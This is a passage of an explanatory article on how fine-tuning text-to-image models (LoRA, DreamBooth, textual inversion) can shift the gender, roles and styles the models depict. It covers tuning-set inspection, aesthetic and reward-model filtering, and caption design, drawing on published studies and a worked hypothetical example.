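# Gender Bias and Loss of Stylistic Diversity in Fine-Tuned Text-to-Image Models

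## Fine-tuning and the kinds of bias it can change

A text-to-image model produces pictures from a written description, called a prompt. Its developer trains a base model on a very large collection of captioned images, after which it can draw most things at least roughly. Fine-tuning trains that base model further on a much smaller set of chosen images, often to get a particular face, character or artistic style. The fine-tuned model can also pick up whatever else those images have in common, including the kinds of people they show.

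A user who wants to reproduce a portrait painter's brushwork might train an adapter (a small add-on file) on twenty of the painter's portraits, nineteen of them showing women, and then ask the adapted model for "an engineer". The picture may have the brushwork but also show a seated woman in an evening dress, against the dark background that all twenty portraits share. Or it may show a man in a hard hat, because the base model already drew engineers that way. We can't tell whether the adapter is responsible for any of this without knowing what the base model would have drawn, which a single picture cannot show.

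### From noise to a picture

Most current models are diffusion models or close relatives. In training, the software takes a captioned image, mixes in a known amount of random noise, and has a neural network estimate that noise from the spoiled image and the caption. For Stable Diffusion, the open model behind much of the research on bias, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Text-To-Image Customization*, write the error that training minimises as

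$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ is a compressed version of the image after $t$ steps of noise, $c$ is the caption in numerical form, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate.

Generation starts from pure noise. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. The network uses these to estimate the noise in the current image, and the software removes some of it. These two steps repeat, typically 20 to 50 times, and a decoder then expands the result into pixels. The guidance scale controls how strongly each step pushes toward the prompt. Some newer models use flow matching, in which the network learns a direction from noise to image. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* and judge the sources of bias to be the same in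 both kinds of model.

The starting noise is different each time, so the same prompt produces different pictures. "A photo of flowers" leaves the colour, shape and background open, and the model has to fill them in. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain what it calls implicit decisions. "An engineer" leaves open the engineer's gender, age, clothes and workplace. A prompt therefore corresponds to a distribution of images, and gender skew is the distance between the split of women and men in that distribution and a stated reference, usually 50/50. Zaleska and colleagues generate 500 images per prompt to estimate it. Small samples are very unreliable for this, because if a model draws women as 10% of its engineers, a batch of ten pictures will contain no women about one time in three.

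It is less settled which part of the model determines the gender of the person depicted. Smith and colleagues point to the text encoder, which may already place "doctor" closer to men before image generation begins. Zaleska and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the eventual gender from the network's internal activations. The classifiers were most accurate after the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to one another, and less accurate after the cross-attention layers, which bring in the prompt. These explanations could both be true. The location matters for fine-tuning because the methods below differ in which of these parts they alter.

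### Four ways to fine-tune

All four methods reduce roughly the same error as the original training, only on new images.

Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights and produces a new checkpoint, a complete set of weights that generates images by itself. *FLUX.2 Klein Training*, a guide from Black Forest Labs, the company behind the FLUX models, puts the training time at days to weeks. *Emu* (2023) found that fine-tuning on a few hundred to a few thousand hand-picked attractive images improved the look of a model's output without narrowing the range of concepts it could depict. That finding does not show whether fine-tuning changed whom the model draws by default.

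LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method for language models, where it cut the number of trainable values in GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000. A layer's weight matrix $W_0$ becomes $W_0 + \gamma BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. For a layer with a million weights (1,000 by 1,000), a correction of rank 16 needs only 32,000 numbers. Training takes one to three hours on a consumer graphics card and produces an adapter, a file that is typically 10 to 200 MB according to Black Forest Labs. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] Training Example* recommends 20 to 40 images for a style, and its tuning set (the images and captions used for fine-tuning) has 27. Each caption begins with an invented trigger word and then describes the content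 but never the style, so that the model associates the style with the trigger word. The sample caption for a picture of a scorpion omits the solid black background because it is part of the style. Similarly, if a user captions twenty portraits of women without writing "woman", the model may associate the trigger word with the sitters' gender as well as the style.

LoRA is the most widely used fine-tuning method, according to *FreeFuse* (2025). *Not All Layers Are Created Equal* (2026) attributes its popularity to small files that are easy to share and reuse. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) counted 232,164 items published up to January 2025 on CivitAI, the most active site for sharing fine-tuned models. About 94% were adapters, including textual inversions, and about 4% were full checkpoints. Developers now plan for fine-tuning. For example, Black Forest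 Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), an open-weight release from October 2026, includes a separate base checkpoint for fine-tuning and supported LoRA at launch.

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) teaches a model one specific subject, such as the user's own dog. It trains every layer for about 1,000 steps on three to five photographs, all captioned with a rare identifier plus a class noun ("a [V] dog"). This took five minutes on a data-centre chip, and the user can then ask for that dog in a bucket or at the Acropolis. The training could also make the model slowly lose the ability to draw other dogs, and the poses could become less varied and closer to those in the photographs. The method includes an extra training term, prior preservation, to counter both effects.

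Textual inversion changes the least. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, froze the entire model and searched for a single new word vector that would make it reproduce three to five given images. This took about two hours per concept and worked for artists' styles as well as objects. Because the method in effect only adds a new word, a prompt that omits the word gives exactly what the base model would have given.

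### Five things that go by the name of bias

Gender skew is the simplest of these biases, because it can be measured by counting, and it has received the most research. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers. Of these, 32 dealt with gender, and 23 of those 32 dealt with occupations.

A model can produce equal numbers of men and women overall and still stereotype their roles, for example by drawing every surgeon as a man and every nurse as a woman. Roles also show in clothes, posture and setting, which counting men and women doesn't measure.

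Sexualised depiction is a bias in how a model shows people. Wagner and Cetinic prompted the ten most downloaded checkpoints on CivitAI with the single words "woman" and "man", using the same starting noise. The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional dress. They also ran a classifier over a sample of 40,636 images that users had posted, and found 6.24 women for every man. About 85% of the images of women had a rating above the all-ages level, against 74% for men. Users wrote the prompts for these images, so the ratio of women to men describes what users make and share. It doesn't measure what an adapter draws when the prompt doesn't mention gender. The rating software also flags women as explicit more readily than men, which probably explains part of the gap in ratings. The subject seems neglected, since Wan and colleagues could list only two papers on explicit content.

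Style leakage means that the tuned style or subject matter appears when the prompt did not ask for it. Yeh and colleagues test for it with prompts that leave out the trigger word. If the portrait adapter gives "a bicycle" the painter's brushwork, the style has leaked. A related problem is that subject matter can come along with a style the user does want. Lee (2026), in *Krea 2 Technical Report*, calls this "content leakage" and presents limiting it as a design goal for a tool that copies the style of a reference image.

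A model loses diversity when its range of styles and compositions narrows, either among pictures from one prompt or across different prompts. This can happen even in pictures without people. Lee argues that many general-purpose models had already converged on a narrow set of default looks before users fine-tuned them, as developers optimised them for reliability. An adapter trained on such a model may have less variety to lose.

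### Perceived gender

Nearly all the counts in this literature, including those above, are based on appearance. An invented engineer in a picture has no gender identity, so "woman" means a figure that a person or a classifier reads as a woman. Most studies allow only two labels; Wan and colleagues found that 6 of their 36 papers used more than two. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) point out in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* that guessing from a face that somebody is non-binary also risks misrepresenting them, so adding a third label would not straightforwardly help. They kept only images with a single face and a classifier confidence of at least 0.9, which excludes ambiguous figures from the count.

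Wagner and Cetinic warn that generated images often mix photographic and cartoon features, which may distort the classifier's results. An adapter that turns photographs into loose oil sketches may therefore change the labels, or the number of faces that pass the filter, without changing the people much. Part of the gender shift measured after fine-tuning would then come from a change in how easily the classifier can read the faces.

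### Amplified compared with what?

Bias amplification means that a model's output is more skewed than some baseline. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, urge caution with the term because it assumes a baseline, which does not always come from the training data. Whether the portrait adapter amplifies bias can depend on which baseline is used. Suppose that women make up 70% of the engineers it draws, that they made up 10% of those the base model drew, and that they hold 20% of engineering jobs in the user's country.

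| Baseline | Women in the baseline | What the adapter's 70% amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50% | 20 points too many women |
| Workforce statistics | 20% | 50 points too many women |
| Tuning set | 95% | less skewed than the paintings |
| Base model | 10% | a swing of 60 points, ending closer to parity |

The same output is biased toward women compared with parity, very unrealistic compared with workforce statistics, less skewed than its training images and more balanced than the output of the model it came from. People disagree about which of the first two standards the output ought to meet. General models already do poorly against workforce statistics. Smith and colleagues cite a study by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of the US figures. But such a gap does not show whether a model exaggerated the bias in its training data or copied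 it.

Comparing a model's output with its training images can overstate how much the model amplifies bias, because captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Seshadri and colleagues found that in Stable Diffusion's training data, 68% of the images of female mechanics had a caption that stated the gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those the model generated. But a prompt like "a photo of the face of an engineer" resembles the captions that don't mention gender, and among training images with those captions, the share of women was also 10%. Across 62 occupations, average amplification fell from 12.6 percentage points to 4.4 when the comparison used only captions that resembled the prompts and lacked gender words. Smith and colleagues still cite the drop from 25% to 10% as an example of amplification,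 without this correction.

The natural baseline for measuring the effect of fine-tuning is the base model, run with the same prompts and settings, but one still has to specify which version of it. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) started from a Stable Diffusion model that researchers had already edited to balance its gender ratios. Full fine-tuning, LoRA, a LoRA variant and DreamBooth all weakened the correction for all six professions tested. This is a loss of balance relative to the edited model, but it may be only a partial return to the original model's gender ratios.

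### When a change is a harm

Users choose an adapter for its style, such as a painter's brushwork, so a change of style is not in itself a harm. The complaint arises when the adapter also changes the people depicted, which nobody asked for. Smith and colleagues argue that skewed images may shift viewers' sense of what is typical, and they cite user studies from 2015 and 2024. The 2015 study predates diffusion models of this kind, and any effect of one hobbyist's adapter on public belief is an inference. That inference is more plausible for an adapter that thousands of people download than for one that stays on its maker's computer. Wan and colleagues add harms of allocation, where skewed images influence a decision about someone, for instance if police used a model to sketch suspects.

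The direction of the change matters too. Gal and colleagues learned a replacement for the word "doctor" from a small, deliberately varied set of images, and their sample images show more perceived gender and ethnic diversity than those generated with the original word. An adapter that generates more women as engineers also counters the usual stereotype, and may improve on its base model by the standard of parity. But if it shows them all in evening dresses, its portrayal of women at work is arguably worse, even though more women appear.

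## Inspecting the training images before fine-tuning

One person can inspect a tuning set of a few dozen images in an afternoon. Doing this before training shows what the images have in common besides their style, which a fine-tuned model could also learn. Inspection alone can't predict what the model will learn, because that also depends on the captions, the training method and the base model.

In a hypothetical example, someone wants to train an adapter to learn one artist's brushwork and colours from a set of 40 paintings. The artist lived in a harbour town and painted both its quay and its living rooms.

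### Counting people, roles and captions

The count should cover people as well as pictures, since one painting can hold several figures. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to do this for about 400 million captioned web images. A detector drew a box around each person, and a classifier labelled the box female, male, mixed or unclear. Two of their rules also suit a small set. In images 256 pixels wide, they dropped any box with a side under 30 pixels, because automatic labels did not reliably match human ones below that size. They also kept "unclear" as a label to avoid guessing.

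A second person should label the figures independently. When Girrbach and colleagues had two people check 648 images, the classifier never confused women with men, but it sometimes inferred a gender from the clothes of a mostly hidden figure where the human annotators chose "unclear". Gender is harder to label in paintings, because an abstract figure may have no readable gender.

Suppose 8 of the harbour painter's 40 pictures show no people. The other 32 contain 39 figures: 26 women, 12 men and one person on a distant quay who is too small to classify as either. Women are therefore 68% of the 38 classified figures.

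The next step is to note each figure's role, pose, clothing and setting. In the invented set, 18 of the 26 women sit or recline, while 10 of the 12 men stand. All four nudes are women. Most of the women are indoors by lamplight, and most of the men are outside against a grey sea.

Gender should then be cross-tabulated with role, because the total can hide opposite patterns.

| What the figure is doing | Women | Men | Share of women |
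|---|---|---|---|
| Posing, with no other activity | 17 | 2 | 89% |
| Housework or childcare | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| Playing music or dancing | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Working at a trade | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| All readable figures | 26 | 12 | 68% |

The bottom row suggests that the adapter will draw more women, but the row for trades suggests that it will draw more men when the prompt is "an engineer". The set has no engineers, so the table can't show which pattern the adapter would follow, but it does show which prompts are worth testing after training.

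There is good evidence from large-scale training that the pairing of gender and role matters. For a long list of social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", Girrbach and colleagues measured the share of women in the training images whose captions contained each word. They then generated images of the same categories with two early versions of Stable Diffusion. A linear fit on the training shares explained about 64% of the variation in the share of women in the generated images. The remaining third or so could come from indirect associations, effects that a straight line misses, or the model itself. The result also concerns pretraining on a vast collection, so it does not establish whether fine-tuning on 40 images has a similar effect on a model that has already learned to depict engineers.

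The last step is to check whether each caption mentions the attributes counted in its picture, because an adapter may associate anything the captions leave out with its trigger word. In the invented set, 20 pictures show only women and seven show only men. The captions mention gender for six of the pictures of women ("a woman sewing") and five of the pictures of men ("an old fisherman"). The rest use wording like "a figure by a window". Of the 16 pictures with these neutral captions, 14 (88%) show women, compared with 74% of all the single-gender pictures. Seshadri and colleagues found that neutral prompts resemble captions without gender words, so the 88% is arguably the better baseline for judging the adapter's output from neutral prompts.

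The same check applies to poses, clothes and rooms. If the women in the images are sitting and no caption mentions it, the model may learn sitting as part of the style.

Images labeled by automatic taggers, which some makers of CivitAI adapters use, still need this check. *Gender Artifacts from Art History to Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio, Doh et al., 2026) used a vision-language model to describe thousands of paintings. The model sometimes wrote "figure" or "person" where the gender was visually obvious, and in a few cases it described the landscape and left out the people.

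Software can help inspect a set too large to count by hand. *REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that searches for patterns in the objects, people and places in an image collection. The user then decides which patterns are a problem.

### What comes with an artistic style

Some of the harbour painter's habits belong to an artistic tradition. Nudes are an obvious example. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) used 3,173 works that the online art collection WikiArt tags as nudes, and four times as many of them showed women as men. But the differences in how art depicts women and men go well beyond nudity, and Riccio and colleagues built a dataset called StyleGender to measure them.

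The dataset's historical part contains 18,631 WikiArt works in 19 styles, of which 10,557 show women and 8,074 show men. Riccio and colleagues checked the labels by hand and removed pictures that clearly showed both. They also left out styles with an extreme gender imbalance, so the dataset can't show how many women a style usually depicts, though it can show how differently a style depicts women and men.

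Riccio and colleagues borrowed the idea of a gender artifact from *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022). A gender artifact is a visual cue that correlates with gender, that a classifier can learn and that a person can interpret, such as a dark background behind men. To find such cues, they removed most of the information from each picture and tested whether software could still predict the gender. The software took a majority vote of the labels of the five most similar pictures in the same set. The score is balanced accuracy (BA), the average of the success rates for women and for men, so random guessing gives 0.50.

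PixelSGA tests coarse colour and brightness. The software shrinks each picture to 14×14 pixels, then 7×7, 4×4, 2×2 and a single pixel, and makes a colour, a greyscale and a black-and-white version at each size. PixelSGA takes the best of the three accuracies at each size and averages over the sizes:

$$\text{PixelSGA} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \max_{\tau}\, \text{BA}(D^{(r,\tau)})$$

Here $R$ is the set of five sizes, $\tau$ is the colour version and $D^{(r,\tau)}$ is the set of pictures after both changes.

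MaskSGA tests the setting and the layout. In one version, rectangles cover the people and the background stays visible. In the other, a flat colour replaces the background too, which leaves only the size and position of the rectangles. MaskSGA is the average of the two accuracies:

$$\text{MaskSGA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{BA}(D^{\text{Mask}}) + \text{BA}(D^{\text{MaskNoBg}})\right)$$

Neoclassicism scored highest among the historical paintings, with a PixelSGA of about 0.70 and a MaskSGA of about 0.64. Art Nouveau was just behind, and Symbolism was close to chance at about 0.52. I find the single-pixel result the most telling.

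In both Neoclassicism and Art Nouveau, a picture's average colour alone predicted the subject's gender about 65% of the time. Colour is also what people fine-tune for. If an artist painted women in warm lamplight and men in grey daylight, an adapter can't learn the full palette without training on images that contain that association.

MaskSGA is the less certain of the two measures. The automatic rectangles missed about a fifth of what human annotators had marked, so some of the gender information may come from parts of people that were still visible.

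Riccio and colleagues then tested two open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Flux.1-dev, first with simple prompts that varied only the gender, viewpoint, pose and style. They generated 500 images per style with each model. Every style scored above chance in both models, but the ranking of styles differed. Rococo, Romanticism and Baroque were among the most gendered in Stable Diffusion, while Impressionism, Post-Impressionism and Contemporary Realism were among the most gendered in Flux. The effect of naming a style therefore depends partly on the base model.

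To compare the models directly with art history, the researchers captioned each historical work, added the name of its style, and had both models generate images from these prompts. The table gives scores for four styles and the average over all 19, calculated from their per-style results.

| Style | PixelSGA: paintings | Stable Diffusion | Flux | MaskSGA: paintings | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
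| Neoclassicism | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Art Nouveau | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Rococo | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Orientalism | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Average of 19 styles | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The models clearly amplified gender bias for Rococo, but the average amplification was modest. Flux scored higher than the paintings on PixelSGA in every style, and Stable Diffusion did in most. On MaskSGA, the paintings scored higher than the generated images in several styles, including Orientalism, Cubism and Surrealism, so the models sometimes weakened the link between gender and setting.

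Some of the average increase may come from the method. Riccio and colleagues replaced "figure" in the captions with "woman" or "man", so every prompt stated the gender. The captions also had to fit within 60 tokens (short pieces of text), which removed details that made individual paintings unusual. Both changes could lead a model to draw more typical women and men than the painter did.

The findings about paintings apply directly to fine-tuning, since a tuning set of Neoclassical works contains the same cues. The amplification is harder to generalize, because Riccio and colleagues prompted models that had learned the styles in pretraining and did not fine-tune any. An adapter might strengthen the same cues, or it might match its 40 training images more closely than the base model matches historical paintings. Because the prompts always stated the gender, the scores don't measure how many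 women a model draws when the prompt leaves gender open.

Computing the two scores on the harbour paintings isn't much use either. With 20 pictures of each gender and no real cue, chance alone would often give scores from 0.42 to 0.58, a range that includes many of the historical MaskSGA scores. For a set this small, a plain table of settings and colours is more informative.

### Filtering for beauty

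Many tuning sets are selected from a larger pool, and people often choose the most attractive or popular images. One widely used tool for this is the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, a small model from the non-profit LAION that predicts how much people would like an image, on a scale from 1 to 10. Researchers often treat 6.5 as the cut-off for high quality. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audits which images pass that cut-off.

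The initial set contained about 1.2 billion web images that had already scored at least 4.5. Only about one in 2,000 of these passed by reaching 6.5. Taylor and colleagues compared how often various words appeared in the passing images' captions with how often chance would predict. Of the identity terms they tested, "woman" or "women" had the strongest positive association with passing, and appeared in 15,706 of these captions. Words for men and for LGBTQ+ people appeared less often than expected. "Gay" or "gays" appeared in 102 of the captions, and "non-binary" in none. Images whose captions mentioned Christians, Hindus or Buddhists were more likely to pass, and those whose captions mentioned Jews or Muslims were less likely.

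These are counts of words, and captions often don't mention the gender of the person shown. The filter may favour pictures of women, or it may favour websites that write "woman" in their captions. Taylor and colleagues raise a similar problem with race, since captions rarely mention that somebody is white.

The art collections don't have this problem because they come with museum or encyclopedia records. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, 177 scored 6.5 or higher. These included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but none came from the museum's African, Oceanian, Islamic or Egyptian holdings. This may be partly because the predictor gives flat pictures higher scores than photographs of objects, and those departments hold many objects.

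Among 81,444 works from WikiArt, the predictor favoured realistic cityscapes, landscapes and portraits, which made up 39% of the collection but 73% of the works that passed. The predictor passed 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, but only one of 762 by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí. Nude paintings almost never passed (3 of 1,923), so a preference for captions about women doesn't imply a preference for nudes. For someone building a tuning set, the loss of styles is probably the more reliable finding. A filter at 6.5 would remove nearly all Cubist and abstract work.

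About 60% of the images used to train the aesthetic predictor came from an English-language photography contest site, with ratings its members gave between 2002 and 2012. Members judged each photograph against a theme, but the predictor does not use the theme. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87% of those ratings. The remaining 6% were images from the web rated by 18 LAION volunteers. LAION's founder combined the three sources according to what he called his "subjective taste".

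Reward models, which are newer tools that score images for beauty, prompt match or human preference, have much the same problem with style. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested them on images that were dark, distorted or unpleasant because the prompt asked for that. In one example, the reward model HPSv3 gave 0.17 to a murky, noisy picture that matched its prompt and 11.56 to a conventionally attractive one that ignored it. Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while typical polished AI images can reach 10 to 15. Guo and colleagues trace part of this to how HPSv3's developers collected its data. Nearly 89% of the annotators were aged 18 to 40, and the developers trained only on pairs of images with very high agreement among annotators. Training only on these pairs removes the pictures people disagree about, which is where unconventional styles would be.

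### What the scores favour in people

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, examined how reward models treat the people in a picture. They used a method called ReNO, which leaves the image model's weights alone and adjusts the random noise that generation starts from:

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} R(G_\theta(\varepsilon, p), p)$$

The image model $G_\theta$ generates a picture from the noise $\varepsilon$ and the prompt $p$. The software then calculates which small change to $\varepsilon$ would raise the reward model's score $R$, makes that change and repeats the process 100 times. Since the prompt and the weights stay the same, the changes in the picture mostly reflect what the reward model scores highly among the things the image model can draw.

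The first experiment measured sexualisation, using prompts for full-body photos of women and men in ordinary situations, such as eating pizza or holding a book. Abdel Magid and colleagues ran a classifier for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content on images from before and after the optimisation, and flagged any image rated above "neutral". With PickScore, a reward model trained on web app users' choices between pairs of images, the share of flagged images rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, averaged over three image models. Such classifiers can flag women more readily, so the second measure is important. The proportion of the visible person that was bare skin, excluding the face, rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Some of the pictures show a clothed woman gradually losing her clothes as the score rises.

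The second experiment tested whether optimisation changed people's perceived race and gender. Each prompt named one of 15 occupations and gave no other details about the person. Abdel Magid and colleagues first searched for starting noise that made the model draw, for example, a Black female doctor from the prompt "photo of a doctor", and then optimised from there. With HPS, another preference model, 89% of the pictures that began as non-White ended up as White. The figure was 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP, a general model for matching images to text. Optimising with ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men, and with CLIP more than 26%.

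These starting points may have been unstable. The researchers had to search for noise that gave an unusual result, so any disturbance might send the model back to its default. They partly addressed this by running the optimisation in reverse, to lower the score. The non-White people then mostly stayed non-White, which suggests that the reward matters and not just the disturbance. Another weakness is that they judged race and gender by similarity in CLIP, and several of the reward models are based on CLIP.

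In a third part of the study, Abdel Magid and colleagues changed no images and instead scored matched pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. These results are the most relevant to choosing a tuning set. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest on average, even for prompts such as "a dishonest person". For occupations, the reward models tended to score men higher in jobs that mostly men hold in the United States, and women higher in jobs that mostly women hold. Men also scored higher in some majority-female jobs, but women did not score higher in any majority-male job. Keeping only the top-scoring pictures of engineers would therefore probably leave a higher proportion of men than in the original pool.

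The direction of the gender effect depends on the reward model and the prompt. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) also used ReNO, but with a newer version of HPS and prompts for a face. Of 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male. The shift toward men came from ImageReward and CLIP on occupation prompts, so the two results don't contradict each other. When Mannering and colleagues edited single features of faces, CLIP's score fell with heavy makeup and lipstick and rose with male features, which fits the earlier shift toward men.

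Researchers who tested five preference models argue that the models' scores mainly reward attractiveness in faces. Attractiveness was the feature most strongly correlated with the score in every model except ImageReward. The LAION-Aesthetics predictor showed no clear pattern, although earrings raised its score and moustaches lowered it.

Choosing images by eye doesn't avoid the problem. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, telling them all were AI-generated when half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, people tended to give higher ranks to faces they found more attractive, even when asked to judge image quality. The effect was weaker with that instruction than when they ranked by aesthetic preference, so the wording of the selection rule makes some difference.

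ReNO shows what the scores favour but not what fine-tuning does. It also searches for extreme pictures, whereas choosing 40 works from an archive can only change the proportions of what is already there. Its results are therefore a better guide to the likely direction of the bias than to its size. In a further experiment that was closer to fine-tuning, Mannering and colleagues used reward scores to train the weights of two image models directly, and the generated faces became younger and more often female. However, training on a reward is a stronger intervention than training on images that happened to score well, and it can also reduce diversity in general.

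Counting the men and women in the full pool, as well as in the selected images, can show where a skew comes from. Suppose the harbour painter left 400 works, and women make up 50% of the figures across all of them but 68% in the 40 that a score picked out. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the filter probably caused most of it. If women make up 68% of the figures in both, the skew comes from the painter, and a different filter won't remove it.

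## How training on a small image set changes what a model draws

Training an adapter on the harbour paintings takes about a thousand steps. In each step, the network estimates the noise in a captioned painting, and the software then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This process doesn't separate brushwork from subject matter, because better guesses about the paint and better guesses about the sitter both reduce the error. *Per-Query Visual Concept Learning* (Malca, Samuel and Chechik, 2025) points out that the standard loss treats all pixels equally, whether they belong to the thing the user wants to teach or to the background.

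The sitter probably matters most when the noise is heavy. Almost none of the painting is visible then, so the estimate with the smallest squared error is an average of all the pictures that could plausibly lie under the noise. For a caption like "a figure by a window, V style", where V is the trigger word, the base model averages over what it saw in pretraining. The average for the harbour set is mostly women in warm light, and each training step moves the model a little closer to it.

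If training continued to a perfect fit, the adapted model would match the tuning set for every caption $c$:

$$P_{\text{tuned}}(\text{woman} \mid c) = P_{\text{set}}(\text{woman} \mid c)$$

Of the 16 harbour paintings whose captions leave out gender, 14 show women, so a model that fit them perfectly would draw women for about 88% of those captions. It would also reproduce the paintings themselves, which is undesirable. In practice, training stops earlier, and the share of women would probably fall between the base model's share and 88%. This range is only a guide, because a prompt like "an engineer, V style" matches none of the captions.

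### "V style" or "a woman, V style"

Suppose a portrait of a woman has the caption "V style". Nothing in the caption indicates a woman, so her presence adds to the base model's error, and training reduces that error by changing what the model draws for V. If the caption is "a woman, V style", the base model already draws a woman in response to the word "woman", so her gender adds little error. Training then mostly ties V to what the other words don't describe, such as the brushwork, the lamplight and her sitting pose. This is the reasoning behind the common advice to describe everything in the picture except the style.

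The closest experimental test comes from Kim, Park and Rhee (2024), in *Selectively Informative Description can Reduce Undesired Embedding Entanglements in Text-to-Image Personalization*. They fine-tuned models on a few pictures of one subject, such as a dog or a perfume bottle, and compared four kinds of caption:

| What the caption contains | Result |
|---|---|
| Only the identifier and class ("a [v] dog") | Nearby objects and backgrounds often reappeared |
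| The same, plus the names of the other objects | Much less of this |
| The same, plus details of the other objects | Usually less still |
| Details of the subject as well | The identifier lost some of the subject's own features |

The bottom row is good evidence for the mechanism because the model associated details with the caption's other words instead of the identifier, even when the user wanted them associated with the identifier.

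Kim and colleagues then asked 130 people to compare pictures from ordinary DreamBooth captions with pictures from the third, more detailed kind. When asked which picture better excluded the unwanted parts of the training images, people chose the detailed captions 68.8% of the time and the ordinary ones 10.9%, and were undecided the rest of the time. The detailed captions didn't reduce the subject's likeness, for which 40.6% preferred them and 36.2% preferred the ordinary ones. Listing the unwanted objects as things to avoid when generating a picture worked less well, so it seems easier to prevent these associations during training than to undo them afterwards.

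This supports the advice for objects and backgrounds. It is weaker evidence for style adapters, because Kim and colleagues left style out of all their measurements. Their scores depend on cutting the subject out of the picture, which can't be done with a style. They also didn't measure gender. It would take little work to test the effect on gender directly by training two adapters on the same portraits, one with "V style" captions and one with "a woman, V style", and counting how many of the engineers each one draws are women. None of the caption experiments discussed here did this.

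Describing a training image's content in its caption doesn't always keep that content out of new images. In *StyleDrop*, Sohn, Ruiz and colleagues (2023) captioned each style image with its content followed by its style, such as "cat" and "watercolor painting", and called this combination "critical" for separating the two. A house from one training picture still reappeared in the background of new ones.

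Even captions that worked perfectly would not balance the output. If training tied gender only to the words "woman" and "man", and not to the style, the prompt "an engineer, V style" would produce the same share of women as the base model. If 10% of the base model's engineers are women, the adapter's share would also be 10%. Training could also change what the model draws for the word "woman". If the word appears in the captions of 20 images of a seated figure in lamplight, the model may come to draw women that way in general. The captions would then have preserved the share of women but made their portrayal more stereotyped.

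### Prompts without the trigger word

Textual inversion adds a word and changes no weights, so it has no effect when the user omits that trigger word. The other methods alter weights that the model uses for every prompt, so they can change its images even without the trigger word.

In *Assessing Open-world Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization*, Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024) measured how far the changes spread. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion separately on each of ten concepts, including a lamp, a cat and two people, using five images per concept. They then ran 10,000 prompts written by real users through the base model and each tuned model, with the same starting noise. Although few of the prompts related to the trained concept, nearly all the pictures changed somewhat, and some no longer matched their prompt at all.

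The second test used the models as classifiers. The researchers added noise to a photograph and checked which class name helped the model estimate that noise most accurately. After DreamBooth training on five images, average accuracy fell by more than 4% on four standard photo collections. Accuracy on the worst-affected classes fell by over 60%, with the models mistaking vacuum cleaners for microwaves, drills and laptops.

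These results show that training can affect pictures from unrelated prompts, but not that it pushes them toward one gender. Comparing pictures made from the same starting noise is a sensitive test that can detect changes in individual pictures even when the overall gender split stays the same. For example, a tuned model could replace some of the base model's men with women and an equal number of its women with men. A gender shift without the trigger word is plausible, but checking for one requires counting the men and women each model draws.

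One likely cause of such a shift is a change in how the model interprets ordinary words in the captions. Ruiz and colleagues, who developed DreamBooth, call this language drift, a term borrowed from work on language models. For example, a model trained on photographs of one dog captioned "a [V] dog" gradually comes to treat "dog" as meaning that particular dog. *SingleInsert* (2023) attributes this to the representation of the class word, "dog", which shifts toward the training image along with that of the identifier, "[V]". If the same happens with the harbour captions, the model would be more likely to draw a "figure" as a woman whether or not the prompt includes V.

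Language drift differs from overfitting, in which the model reproduces particular training images too closely. An overfitted dog adapter draws the trained dog in the same pose and place as in its photographs, while language drift makes other dogs look like the trained one. Both problems tend to get worse with longer training. Ruiz and colleagues saw the range of poses shrink, especially when they trained for too long, and Malca and colleagues report that images generally become less varied and follow prompts less closely as fine-tuning progresses.

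### How much prior preservation protects

DreamBooth counters both problems by having the base model generate pictures of the class before training starts, about 1,000 of them in the original setup. Training then mixes these with the user's own images:

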